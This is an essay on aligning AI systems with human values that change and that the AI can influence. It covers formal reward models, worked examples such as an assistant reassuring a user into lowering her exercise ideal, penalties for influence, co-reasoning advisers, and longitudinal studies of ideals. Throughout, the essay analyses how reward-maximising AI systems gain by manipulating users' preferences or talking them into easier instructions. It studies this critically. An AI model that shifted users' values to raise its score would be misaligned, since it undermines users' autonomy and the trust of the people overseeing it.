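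The paper adds θ, which covers anything in the person that affects how they judge the AI's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R(s, a, s′; θ), where s is the state, a the action and s′ the next state. The AI's action affects both the state and θ, through the probabilities P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a). The same person can therefore give the same action a high score at one time and a low score later, so somebody has to decide which scores count.

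In the paper's main example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob currently scores being exposed at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once he believes the theories, he scores each further exposure at 100. Over three steps, exposing him totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone totals 30. An AI that maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him.

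A second story in the paper has the same mathematical structure. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. If it nudges her anyway, she becomes energetic and is glad it did. Many people would object to what the AI does to Bob and be less troubled by what it does to Diana, but no rule based only on the numbers can treat the two cases differently.

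The three most natural objectives differ in whose values they use to judge each step.

| Objective | Whose values judge each step | Similar existing practice | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Learning someone's preferences once, then training an AI on them | Keeps the person as they were |
| Real-time reward | The person's at that moment | Recommending whatever gets clicks over time | Rewards making the person easier to please |
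| Final reward | The person's at the end | Training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers | Rewards influence even more strongly |

Real-time reward gives an AI a reason to influence people whenever the changed person would be sufficiently easier to satisfy. The paper proves a version of this for a simple case in which a person's values can change once and never change back. If the new values allow a higher long-run average reward than the original ones, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. Making the AI plan only two steps ahead would protect Bob, since exposing him would then yield a reward of 0 and leaving him alone would yield 20. But short planning creates other problems, since a system that looks only one step ahead may show people clickbait without accounting for their later disillusionment.

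Under final reward, even one step is enough for the AI to convert Bob. The converted Bob approves of the change, and his earlier objections no longer count.

Initial reward seems safer because an AI can't improve its score by changing the standard, but the AI can still have a reason to keep the person from changing. In the paper's example, a human player in a cooking game starts out wanting only to deliver finished dishes, but would come to enjoy handling onions after trying it. A robot that judges by the player's initial tastes has a reason to keep the player away from the onions, even when using them would raise the game score. Relearning the player's preferences from time to time might not help, because a player who has never handled an onion would express the same preferences again.

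Freezing the standard does not always keep the person the same either. In the paper's hydration example, which it describes as rather implausible, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI that judged him by his original aim would frighten him about dehydration until he aimed for three, because he would then drink two. Charlie would reach his original goal but be anxious and feel that he was still falling short.

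### Coaching or reassurance

An assistant that aims at an ideal self faces the same choice of objectives. Suppose Marta exercises one day a week and would ideally exercise five, a gap of four days. Her assistant can take three steps, each either coaching or reassurance. A step of coaching adds half a day to her weekly exercise. A step of reassurance, such as telling her that one day is plenty for someone so busy, lowers her ideal by a day.

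| After three steps | Coaching | Reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Days she exercises | 2.5 | 1 |
| Days she would ideally exercise | 5 | 2 |
| Gap from her current ideal | 2.5 | 1 |
| Gap from her starting ideal | 2.5 | 4 |

A system that minimises how far she falls short of her current ideal will reassure her rather than coach her. Coaching is better by the ideal she started with, because it leaves her 2.5 days short of it, compared with four days for reassurance.

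The objectives in the formal model add up scores over every step, which gives the same ranking here. If each step counts the gap from Marta's ideal at the time, coaching produces gaps of 3.5, 3 and 2.5, a total of 9, and reassurance produces gaps of 3, 2 and 1, a total of 6. If every step is measured against her final ideal, reassurance's total falls to 3 while coaching's stays at 9, because the early steps are no longer measured against the ideals she held at the time. If every step is measured against her starting ideal, coaching does better, with a total of 9 to reassurance's 12.

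Shorter planning wouldn't protect Marta as it protected Bob, because reassurance involves no initial setback, and even one step of it leaves a smaller gap than one step of coaching. This result depends on the invented rates. If coaching added more than a day per step, the system would coach. But the rates are not obviously unfair, since changing a habit usually takes more effort than excusing one. The system also doesn't need to understand what it is doing to Marta. If training rewards smaller gaps and reassuring replies produce them, it will learn to give reassuring replies.

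Marta's ideal could change for reasons that have nothing to do with the assistant, so the assistant should not simply write down her first answer and hold her to it. Suppose she injures her knee before the coaching starts, and her physiotherapist advises two days a week. She agrees, so her ideal falls from five days to two.

Two steps of coaching would bring Marta to the right level of two days a week. But a system that still judged her by five days would record her as three days short. It would count a third step as progress because the gap would shrink from 3 days to 2.5, although she would now be exercising more than she should. If the coaching continued at the same rate, the system would reach a perfect score when she was exercising five days a week on an injured knee. It would also have a reason to discourage her from listening to the physiotherapist, in case she stopped at two.

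The system that follows her current ideal also does badly. It could close the new gap by reassuring her again until she believes that the one day she already manages is enough.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight objectives and finds that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. One uses a single "privileged" set of values throughout, and the paper puts Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition in this category. This approach works if someone has picked the right values, but picking them is the original problem. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every set of values the person could come to hold.

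In Marta's case before the injury, that cautious rule permits the three steps of coaching because, even if reassurance had lowered her ideal to two days, she would be closer to it at 2.5 days than at one. But suppose a fourth round of reassurance could have lowered her ideal to one day. A Marta who wanted exactly one day would prefer that the assistant did nothing, so the rule would forbid the coaching merely because the assistant could have talked her out of wanting to exercise more. Kanwal and Tran reject the rule for a similar reason, since they expect it to recommend inaction in many real situations.

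### All advice influences people

The most common answer to this argument is that it implies every adviser does something wrong. Marta's physiotherapist also changed her ideal, and was right to. Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence preferences and don't think this is bad in itself. They point out that schools deliberately teach fairness and self-control, and that public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking.

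This is a good answer to anyone who wants an assistant to have no influence. But the physiotherapist lowered Marta's ideal because of her knee, and would have given a healthy patient different advice. The gap-minimising assistant would reassure her whatever the state of her knee, because a lower ideal improves its score. A human coach can also have a bad incentive, such as wanting to keep a client happy, but usually judges success by something other than whether the client has stopped hoping for more.

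Marta would also lose some control over her goals, even if she were content. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. If her assistant persuades her to want to do what she already does, she achieves her goal, but the assistant has played a large part in setting it.

An assistant that knows its user well may be unusually good at changing the user's ideal. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for systems that learn what each individual wants, but concedes that such a system would know which arguments and emotional appeals work best on each user. It warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts people's wishes to suit its own objectives while seeming to serve those wishes. For example, an assistant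 run by a company that sells gym classes might raise Marta's ideal to seven days.

Marta might welcome some influences, such as medical advice, but not want anyone to talk her into settling for less. The changing-reward model can't express this preference directly because its reward functions score the AI's actions, not changes in values. The paper acknowledges this limitation. It is serious for ideals because an ideal self is partly made up of what a person wishes they wanted.

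### Penalties for influence

Developers could penalise a system for influencing its users. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried this with simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They trained a recommender to maximise long-term engagement, in a setting where users with certain preferences were more predictable and so easier to engage. The recommender pushed users towards those preferences. The researchers then trained another version that was also rewarded for choosing items that would have suited users' initial preferences and their "natural" ones, meaning those they would have developed with random recommendations.

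| How well the recommended items suited | Ordinary recommender | Penalised recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Users' current preferences (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Users' "natural" preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced unwanted shifts, even when the researchers trained the recommender on a learned model of the users. The paper describes the loss of engagement as slight, but it was about 30%, which a company might not accept. The experiment also used simulated users, and their preferences were for types of content.

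A penalty would help Marta too. If the system lost more than half a point for each day by which her ideal moved, reassurance would score worse than coaching, because its gap of 1 plus a penalty of more than 1.5 would exceed coaching's 2.5. But a penalty on any movement from her starting ideal would also discourage the assistant from telling her about the risks to her knee. It is better to compare her ideal with what she would have wanted without the assistant, since she would have heard from the physiotherapist anyway, but the system then has to predict what that would have been.

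That prediction becomes harder if Marta's friends all use similar assistants. Their ideals may fall and lower hers, even if she has switched off her own assistant. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) examines how the strength of alignment interacts with social networks and changing conditions across a population.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing the incentive instead of penalising the change. When the proposed system works out how good an action would be, it ignores any benefit that comes from changing the user's preferences. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing in the way beside a river. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the water, while the proposed one takes the long way round unless the person has already fallen in. An assistant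 built this way would ignore any benefit from lowering Marta's ideal, but it could still respond to her injury.

In a simulated content recommender, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but it didn't stop the drift. Even random recommendations changed users' preferences somewhat, because the simulation assumed that users grow more interested in whatever they see. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, removing the incentive makes a system safe only if its unintended effects are harmless. If people form ideals partly by answering questions about them, an assistant with no reason to change Marta's ideal could still change it by asking every morning whether she had exercised.

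### An incentive is not yet an effect

An incentive can exist without having any effect. Carroll and colleagues chose a simulation in which the recommender would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and they cautioned that this would not happen in every real setting. They also noted that nobody had yet measured how much preferences are manipulated in practice.

An assistant would lower someone's ideal to improve its score only if its developers trained it on a score that depends on the ideal. This might happen with a system built to Lang's design if they rewarded it for closing the gap between users and their ideals. The assistant would also have to learn during training that reassuring users raises its score, which it can't do if the effect takes months and each training conversation lasts minutes. Ordinary training on users' approval might produce the same reassuring replies, but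 it would do so because people like hearing them, whether or not they narrow the gap.

The user must also be open to persuasion. Marta's ideal fell by a day with each reassuring message only because the example was set up that way. If she has wanted to exercise five days a week ever since her father's heart attack, three such messages may leave her ideal unchanged and make her trust the assistant less.

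## The case for reasoning with the user, or for following other standards

If Marta wanted to exercise five days a week in January and says in March that two are plenty, her assistant could ask what happened in between before concluding that her ideal has fallen. Lang's proposal depends on conversations like this, in which the user and the AI work out together what the user's ideal now is. Others want an AI to meet the standards of a good assistant, or to follow its user's instructions sensibly, instead of aiming at the user's ideal self.

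### The Anchoring Problem

Lang's adviser can revise its model of the person its user hopes to be, so it has to decide what to do when she says the model is wrong. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. The adviser can "drop anchor" and keep the values she began with, or "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever she says now. Always dropping anchor will hold her to values she has outgrown, but if the adviser always chases the horizon, she can abandon any ideal as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

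His main example is a lapsed vegetarian. The adviser believes she hopes to give up meat again, so it suggests that she decline a host's meat dish. She replies that she doesn't identify with the person it describes. If she and the adviser have understood each other, her reply has three possible explanations.

| What has happened | What she is likely to say | What the adviser should do |
|---|---|---|
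| The model was faulty | She never held this ideal | Correct the model |
| Her values have changed | She no longer holds this ideal | Update the model |
| Her will is weak, and she is presenting this as a change | Either of these, perhaps sincerely | Keep the model for now and ask more questions |

The first two cases are easy to tell apart if the user is honest and knows herself well. Weakness of will, which philosophers call akrasia, is harder to detect because she says the same things as in the other cases. She may still believe that eating meat is wrong, but say otherwise because she wants the dish and doesn't want to feel like a hypocrite.

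Lang takes a second example from Giubilini and Julian Savulescu. A user has told his adviser that he is a utilitarian, someone who thinks people should do whatever produces the most good overall. The adviser recommends giving away his spare wealth, and the user decides that utilitarianism demands too much. He may have discovered that he never fully believed in it, which Lang counts as a legitimate change. Or he may just want to keep his money. Lang distrusts the step from "I find this intolerably hard to live by" to "this asks too much of people", because living up to an ideal often feels too hard at the time. But he accepts that someone who has sincerely changed his mind might give the same explanation.

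### Acting for reasons one does not yet grasp

To separate excuses from real changes, Lang uses the philosopher Agnes Callard's 2018 account of aspiration, the process of trying to acquire a value one doesn't yet fully have. Suppose a man starts going to concerts because he hopes to come to love classical music. He can't be going out of love for the music yet. He may go because a friend he admires will be there, while suspecting that the music contains something he can't yet hear. Callard calls reasons like his "proleptic", meaning that he understands part of the reason now but will fully understand the rest only if he comes to love the music.

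This complicates the idea of a stable ideal. The man might first say he wants to be "cultured", and two years later say he wants to be able to follow what each player in a string quartet is doing. A researcher comparing the two answers would probably record a change, even though the man may have been pursuing the same thing throughout and only later become able to describe it. An aspirant's early statement is also a poor specification for an AI because it leaves out what he is trying to reach, which he can't yet describe.

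Callard also distinguishes two kinds of conflict between values. In Lang's example of an extrinsic conflict, a visitor has one day in a town with both good hiking and a world-class orchestra. She can't do both, but her love of hiking doesn't count against her love of Beethoven, and she can weigh one against the other. The vegetarian's conflict is intrinsic. From the point of view she endorses, the taste of meat is no reason to eat it, but from another, which she has never quite lost, it is a very good reason. She can't weigh the two because each leaves out what is important from the other. When her will fails, she cites the view she endorses but acts on the other.

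An aspirant may have the same conflict, but tries to resolve it by understanding the new value better. Other people can help, although nobody can make someone else love music.

Lang concludes that an adviser should normally, but not always, support the view its user endorses after deliberation. Feelings that conflict with a person's stated ideal sometimes lead to a better one. Huckleberry Finn, for example, helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong, and an adviser that always backed Huck's considered judgement would have told him to turn Jim in.

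### Co-reasoning

Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the user and the AI continually give each other reasons. The AI can compare years of behaviour and statements, while the user knows how her life feels and what has happened offline. This AI has more authority than one that simply agrees with her, but it doesn't decide for her.

The adviser would first ask the reluctant utilitarian whether he used to believe in the theory, what he was thinking and feeling when it suggested giving the money away, and why the theory no longer seems right to him. It would then decide whether to revise its models. It might conclude that he now accepts a milder duty, to prevent serious harm when he can do so without much sacrifice, or that he was never a utilitarian.

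The exchange assumes that people keep their values unless something has changed. A user who disowns an old ideal therefore has to explain what changed, and the adviser has to explain any doubts it has about her answer. She only has to show that she really holds the new ideal, not that it is a good one. Lang sets a heavier burden of proof for changes that are abrupt, large and poorly explained than for small changes with an obvious cause. Marta could satisfy the adviser quickly by mentioning her knee and her physiotherapist. If she dropped from five days of exercise to none overnight and said only that she no longer liked it, the adviser would ask more questions.

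Her feelings also count as evidence. If she feels she has betrayed herself, that suggests weakness of will, whereas if her old ideal now seems foreign to her, that suggests a real change. Lang treats both signs as fallible. If the evidence remains unclear, the adviser should leave its models of her unchanged until it has an adequate explanation, though it never forbids her to do anything.

This is a sensible way to handle a user who makes excuses, but it fits awkwardly with Callard's account. Lang says that co-reasoning suits aspirants because they need someone to talk to. Yet an aspirant can't fully explain her new reasons, so a burden of proof may be hardest to meet for people whose ideals are changing in the way Callard describes. Suppose a lawyer begins to feel that she should be doing something else, but can't say anything more definite. The adviser can't tell whether she is just tired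 or her ideals are changing. If it waits for evidence, it will in practice hold her to her old ideal, because it will keep helping her to become a partner in her firm.

Lang could reply that a good adviser would take the lawyer's unease seriously and help her explore it, since he allows that a feeling she hasn't endorsed may be a new aspiration. That would be better for her, but the outcome would then depend on the adviser's skill in recognising which vague feelings deserve attention, and Lang leaves many of the rules of the conversation for later work.

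Users also can't personalise everything about the adviser. Lang concludes that letting them choose its theory of how values change would be self-defeating. If a user later wanted to revise the theory, the adviser would have to use the old theory to judge whether the revision was genuine, and accepting the revision would remove the authority for that judgement. Developers must therefore choose one theory for everyone, which makes it harder for a user to disagree with her adviser about what counts as changing her mind than about an issue such as vegetarianism.

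### Predicting a decision and making one

The philosopher Matthieu Queloz doubts that a model of someone's values can guide an AI at all. Lang reports that he argues values don't form a consistent system from which a machine can extrapolate without losing something. Queloz therefore objects that a personalised adviser "seeks to predict what the agent must decide".

A model trained on the diaries of the woman choosing between law and botany might give a 70% probability that she will choose law. Even if that figure is accurate, it doesn't give her a reason to choose law, because she hasn't decided yet and her choice will partly determine what she values afterward. If she picks law because the model predicted she would, she has substituted a forecast for her own decision.

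Lang replies that the objection works only against advisers that tell users what their ideals are or what to do, because an adviser that reasons with users leaves the decision to them. He agrees with Queloz that AI may help people bear the burden of choosing but shouldn't relieve them of it.

The reply works for decisions that the adviser puts to her openly, but much of the adviser's influence comes earlier, when it uses its model of her to choose its advice and to decide which of her statements to challenge. If the model predicts that she will become a lawyer, she will have to argue for botany but not for law. She still makes the final choice, but the prediction has made botany harder to choose.

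### Interference

Lang discusses a version of this worry as the "interference problem", in which an adviser that tries to describe a user's values may end up shaping them. People tend to trust machines too much, and may do so even about their own values. If an adviser tells Alex that she cares more about success than about her family, and she believes it because the adviser has read all her email, she may start to live that way. The description would then become true even if it was false at first.

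He expects the risk to be small for someone who consults the adviser occasionally out of curiosity, and much greater for someone isolated and impressionable who accepts its answers as automatically as a man with memory loss trusts his notebook. He also expects the risk to depend on whether the adviser confines itself to plain factual statements or exploits emotions and biases.

Like Kanwal and Tran, Lang accepts that an adviser will influence its users. He suggests letting them choose how forceful it is, with a restrained style as the default. He adds that advertisers, political campaigns, friends and family already influence people's values, and that the worst of these influences lack the consent and oversight that a personal adviser would have. Many separate advisers should also be less dangerous than a single system run by a state.

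Consent is the weakest part of this argument. Lang himself notes that a user can't easily foresee how an adviser tailored to her would behave or affect her. Having many advisers is also a limited safeguard. A million people may each have a personal assistant, but if one company trained the underlying model, all the assistants may have the same tendency to reassure people.

### Changes the adviser caused

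Lang gives three explanations for a disowned ideal but omits a fourth, that the adviser really has changed the user's values. He recognises this possibility when he discusses interference, but the questions he gives the adviser aren't designed to detect it.

Suppose Marta's assistant has spent a year telling her that people as busy as she is do well to exercise at all. Her ideal has fallen by a quarter of a day each month, from five days of exercise a week to two. She says truthfully that she no longer wants five, and she can point to her busy schedule as a good explanation. She doesn't feel she has betrayed herself, and her former self now seems foreign to her. By Lang's signs, this is a genuine change.

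The burden of proof won't help much either, because it is heaviest for abrupt changes and no single month's change was large. A fall of three days in one week would have prompted questions. Comparing Marta's present answer with her original one would reveal the total change, but she would already have an explanation for it that the assistant had given her.

The assistant can search its own transcripts, which gives it some evidence that Marta lacks. If it finds forty reassuring messages before the decline and no mention of an injury or a new job, it has reason to suspect that it influenced her. Such a search could expose crude steering, but it can't show whether the reassurance changed her ideal, because she might have lowered it anyway, and the assistant may have been responding to doubts she already had. Working out which came first requires estimating what she would have wanted without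 the assistant, and the need for that same estimate made penalties for influence hard to design.

The assistant also has a conflict of interest if training has rewarded it for narrowing the gap between users and their ideals, because accepting a lower ideal as genuine narrows that gap. A separate system or a person could review the transcripts instead, and friends who remember what Marta used to want could challenge her explanation. Lang mentions communities of this kind as a counterweight to the adviser's influence.

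Co-reasoning can also interfere by preserving an ideal. One of Lang's sample questions is whether the utilitarian's ideals have seemed too demanding before and he "rose to the occasion". A friend might well ask that, but the question isn't neutral, because it encourages him to see giving up as a lack of courage. If he would have abandoned utilitarianism without the conversation but keeps it because of the question, the adviser has influenced his ideal, even though comparing his ideals before and after would show no change.

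Co-reasoning is therefore better suited to detecting when users deceive themselves than when an adviser has misled them. It is also still a philosophical proposal, so there are no results on how often such an adviser would distinguish an excuse from a sincere change in values.

### Norms for an assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* moves the target away from the individual user. It accepts that asking what a person would want if they were better informed can handle some changes in what people want, such as the would-be surgeon's. But people also change through drift, transformative experiences, or their own decisions. Alex could start putting her career ahead of her weekly calls without learning any new facts. Neither version of her would be better informed than the other, so differences in information can't determine which one the AI should serve.

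The paper proposes that an AI should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role. For a narrow tool, the task determines those standards. A general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, which differs from its user's ideal self. A good assistant admits that it is unsure what someone values. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options and stays neutral about which is best. It recognises that people's values can take priority over their immediate requests, and lets those values develop without manipulating them. It also respects everyone else, so it might try to talk an angry person out of doing harm, and might refuse to give direct help.

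This departs less from current practice than it may seem. When developers train chatbots on human judgements, raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than say what they want for themselves. The paper argues that these ratings, which developers often describe as people's preferences, already teach a model a standard for its role.

One clear advantage of the proposal for Marta is that the assistant gains nothing by lowering her ideal, because nobody scores it on the gap between that ideal and how much she exercises. Her stated wish to exercise five days a week is still useful evidence about how to help her. If that evidence is a little out of date, the assistant may give some poor advice, but it won't steadily push her towards an ideal she no longer holds.

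Under the proposal, a good assistant lets values develop in "normatively acceptable" ways, so someone still has to judge which changes are acceptable. The paper leaves that decision to society as a whole and offers its description of a good assistant as a set of suggestions. Raters would also have difficulty enforcing this standard, because a reassuring message to Marta may look kind when read in isolation, while any harm would come from the cumulative effect of forty such messages.

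### Following instructions can also reward steering

An assistant that simply did what it was told might seem to avoid these difficulties, since it would need no theory about who its user hopes to be. But the same paper shows that it could still have a reason to change its user. Let c stand for the current context, such as the instruction the user has just given, and s for the state of the world. The reward R(s, c) measures how well the assistant does under that instruction. If developers build it to maximise its total reward over T steps, its objective is:

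U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T)

The assistant's total depends on which instructions it gets, so it can raise the total by getting the user to give easier ones. Suppose Marta asks for help to go running. She often skips runs, so the assistant averages 4 points out of 10. When she asks for a playlist for the couch, it averages 9. Over three conversations, helping her run earns 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. If the assistant spends the first conversation talking her out of running, which earns nothing, and then makes two playlists, it earns 0 + 9 + 9 = 18. It scores higher by changing what she asks for, even though it follows her instructions in only two of the three conversations.

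The paper suggests removing this incentive by having the assistant rank outcomes only when they involve the same instructions at the same times. If Marta asks for running plans throughout, the assistant would prefer a good plan to a bad one, but it would have no preference between a future in which she asks for running plans and one in which she asks for playlists. It would then have no reason to persuade her to switch. The paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to build such preferences into systems at scale.

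### What two developers ask of their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, in October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says the company wants its models to understand people's intentions and values as well as interpret specific instructions. OpenAI still treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new guidance also covers how a model should use past conversations and memories to understand what someone wants.

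OpenAI's Model Spec addresses the gap between what people ask for and what they might want on reflection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't privately decide what he "really" wants, or treat its prediction of what he might later decide as a decision he has made. Mowshowitz sums up the position as saying that the AI should warn people who are being foolish and then let them go ahead. This is close to Queloz's objection, written as a rule for a product.

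Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models puts more weight on character and judgement. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, reject "naive instruction-following" as an account of helpfulness. They ask Claude to consider what users want right now, the goals behind the request, and the standards users would take for granted. Claude should also respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, and care about their long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. The constitution says people may rely on Claude for some tasks, such as writing code, but it matters whether they would endorse that reliance on reflection.

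That is a much narrower use of reflection than Yudkowsky's, because it concerns only whether a person would approve of one way of using an assistant. Neither document makes the user's ideal self the target. If a user mentions that she hopes to become more patient, both give the model reason to take this into account, but neither requires it to measure her progress. These approaches therefore depend less on stated ideals being stable than Lang's adviser does. An ideal that lasts only a month can still help an assistant interpret requests the user makes during that time.

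Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models may behave differently. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic's constitution includes a similar warning about Claude. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

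### The cost of following instructions

The man who hopes to become more patient with his brother is one of those difficult cases. He asks the assistant for another insulting message to send his brother. It suggests that he may regret it, and he tells it to go ahead. Writing the message respects his right to run his own life. But if this happens every fortnight, the assistant will have helped him send 26 insults in a year, all at his clear request, and he may be no more patient than when he started.

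The user's instructions are better evidence than his clicks, since he has to put what he wants into words and the assistant can object before it complies. But they still express what he wants at the time, and he gives these instructions when he is angry. Memory could make this worse, because an assistant that learns from his earlier messages that he likes a harsh tone will write the next insult more fluently, unless it also remembers that he wants to stop.

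He could try to protect himself by giving an instruction in advance. On Sunday, while calm, he tells the assistant to hold any message to his brother until the following morning. On Tuesday, furious, he tells it to forget that and send the message now. If the latest instruction always takes priority, Sunday's instruction fails on the only occasions when he needs it. If Sunday's instruction takes priority, the assistant has to judge whether he has lost his temper or changed his mind. It then faces the Anchoring Problem after two days instead of several years.

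## How long people's ideals last

How often an assistant runs into the Anchoring Problem depends on how long ideals last when nobody is trying to change them. Researchers have seldom asked the same people to describe their ideal selves twice, years apart. More often they have tracked something similar, such as the gap between people's actual and ideal selves, the futures they hope for, their life goals, or their ideal partner.

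### Ideal selves over two years

The most direct evidence comes from Fairchild's (1964) doctoral dissertation, *The Stability Of The Self-Concept In Junior College Students*, which followed 600 people who entered Long Beach City College in California in 1961. They filled in a questionnaire that scored how they saw themselves and how they would like to be, and 550 of them filled it in again in 1963. By then 198 of the 550 had left the college.

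| Average score, 1961 → 1963 | Stayed at college (352) | Left college (198) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual self | 177.0 → 182.7 | 177.1 → 186.6 |
| Ideal self | 225.4 → 225.9 | 227.0 → 228.1 |
| Gap between them | 53.3 → 46.0 | 50.5 → 44.5 |

Both groups came to think better of themselves while their average ideals hardly changed, so the gap between actual and ideal self narrowed. The same happened to 33 students on a two-year nursing course, whose scores rose by 9.7 points for the actual self and 0.1 for the ideal.

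This is encouraging for anyone who wants an AI to serve people's ideals, but less so than it looks, because averages can stay the same while individuals change a great deal. Ruth, Omar and Lena reversed all their priorities without changing their overall average. Similarly, a student who stopped wanting to be competitive and started wanting to be kind could have had the same ideal score in both years.

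The scale also left little room for ideals to rise. The highest band of scores that Fairchild plotted ended at 245, so an average of 225 means that most students wanted nearly every good quality on the list. They differed much less in their ideals than in their views of themselves (standard deviations of 9.5 and 18.0). Fairchild suggested that the ideal was stable because it was a social stereotype. If he was right, his students may mostly have been reporting what Californians of the time admired. A total score also can't show which of two admirable qualities a user would put first when she can't have both, which an assistant needs to know.

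### A steady gap and a steady ideal

Researchers have more often retested how far people feel they fall short of their ideals than the ideals themselves. *Discrepancies confer vulnerability to depressive symptoms* followed 127 first-year undergraduates over three waves and measured how far they felt they fell short of their own standards. The students' rank order on this measure stayed largely the same, although the size of the shortfall went up and down somewhat.

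Other researchers use repertory grids, in which people rate themselves, their ideal selves and the people they know on the same set of descriptions. *The Organization of Self-Knowledge in Adolescence* cites retest correlations of .78 to .92 for the distance between the actual and ideal selves in these grids. Retest correlations for self-discrepancy questionnaires have been more moderate over four to six months.

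None of these figures measures how stable the ideal is. Suppose a man rates his patience at 4 and his ideal patience at 7, and a year later rates them at 6 and 9. The gap is 3 both times, but his ideal has risen by 2 points. Among Fairchild's students, by contrast, the average ideal stayed steady while the gap shrank.

The gap may reflect the actual self more than the ideal. Fairchild's students varied about twice as much in how they saw themselves as in how they wanted to be, so differences in self-regard probably accounted for most of the differences in their gaps. If the same is true elsewhere, a high retest correlation for the gap may mainly mean that people who think badly of themselves continue to do so.

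### Which one moves in therapy

Psychotherapists have long tried to narrow the gap between how people see themselves and how they would like to be. In 1954 John Butler and Gerard Haigh, who worked with the psychologist Carl Rogers, published a study of 25 people in counselling. Each client sorted 100 self-descriptions once by how well they fitted the client's present self and once by how well they fitted the client's ideal self. The two arrangements were on average unrelated before counselling, and their average correlation was .34 afterwards.

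The correlation between clients' actual and ideal selves would rise whether they came to see themselves as more like their ideals or settled for ideals more like themselves. To find out which happened, a researcher has to compare each client's ideal before and after counselling. Fairchild's results suggest that most of the change might be in the actual self, but his students were not in therapy or trying to change their standards.

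Some therapists now deliberately work on clients' ideals. *Treatment of depression from a self-regulation perspective* (Strauman and Eddington, 2017) describes self-system therapy, a brief treatment in which therapists ask clients what they want, how they are trying to get it, why they aren't getting it and what they could do differently. In the last phase, clients can work on reducing their self-discrepancies, pursuing their goals more effectively, or evaluating and modifying their standards. In two randomised trials, the therapy did better than cognitive therapy for depressed people who had particular difficulty pursuing their goals.

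Those trials don't show how far anyone's ideals moved, but the therapy would make little sense if adults could never revise their standards in a short course of treatment. Revising them may also be desirable, since the study of 127 undergraduates found that feeling short of one's standards predicted later increases in depressive symptoms, while depressive symptoms did not predict changes in the shortfall. A therapist might therefore lower Marta's exercise ideal on purpose but, unlike the gap-minimising assistant, would tell her so.

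### Hopes that stay and hopes that arrive

Studies of possible selves seem to disagree about how long hopes last in old age. *Continuity and Change in Possible Selves in Later Life* (Frazier et al., 2000) found that older adults' hopes and fears for themselves remained stable over five years. *The dynamics of possible selves in old age* reports on 206 people aged 70 to 103 in the Berlin Aging Study. Over four years, 72% of them added new domains of hope and 53% added new fears.

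Both findings can be true because people can gain hopes without losing any. A woman of 74 might hope to stay in her own flat and to see her granddaughter often. Four years later, she might still hope for both, and also hope to walk without a stick. All her original hopes would have lasted, but she would be among the 72% who added a new domain. Frazier and colleagues found that when possible selves did change, it was generally because new domains had become important, above all health.

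If an assistant kept using the woman's original list, everything on it would still be correct, but it would leave out a third of what she now hopes for. The assistant would keep arranging visits from her granddaughter but would not suggest a physiotherapist.

The Berlin percentage also counts people rather than hopes, so someone who added one domain to a list of six counts the same as someone who replaced all six. Grouping hopes into domains can hide change too. If a man hopes at 70 to run a half-marathon and at 75 to climb his own stairs, both hopes are about health, but he needs quite different help with each.

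The Berlin participants' hopes often concerned their personal characteristics, which makes them similar to ideal selves, but many concerned health or relationships. The participants were also at an age when failing health gives people new things to hope for and fear. Those who added matching hopes and fears about health, focused on keeping what they had, and took on few new domains of hope became less satisfied with life. Illness might explain both this pattern and the drop in satisfaction, so the finding doesn't show that new hopes make old people happier. It is still a reason for an AI assistant not to treat every new hope as a distraction from a person's existing plan.

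### Life goals from eighteen to forty

The best evidence over longer periods concerns goals. *Stability and Change in Personality Traits and Major Life Goals From College to Midlife* (Atherton, Grijalva and colleagues, 2020) uses a survey that began in 1992 with 508 students in their first week at the University of California, Berkeley. The students rated the importance of about two dozen life goals several times during college, and 251 of them did so again at about age 40. The table gives the rank-order correlations, corrected for measurement error.

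| Kind of goal | Age 18 to 22 | Age 18 to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | .80 | .63 |
| Family and relationships | .58 | .58 |
| Aesthetic (being creative or artistic) | .65 | .57 |
| Political | .50 | .46 |
| Social (helping people in need) | .63 | .44 |
| Hedonistic (having fun) | .55 | .41 |
| Economic (career and wealth) | .67 | .36 |
| Average | .63 | .49 |

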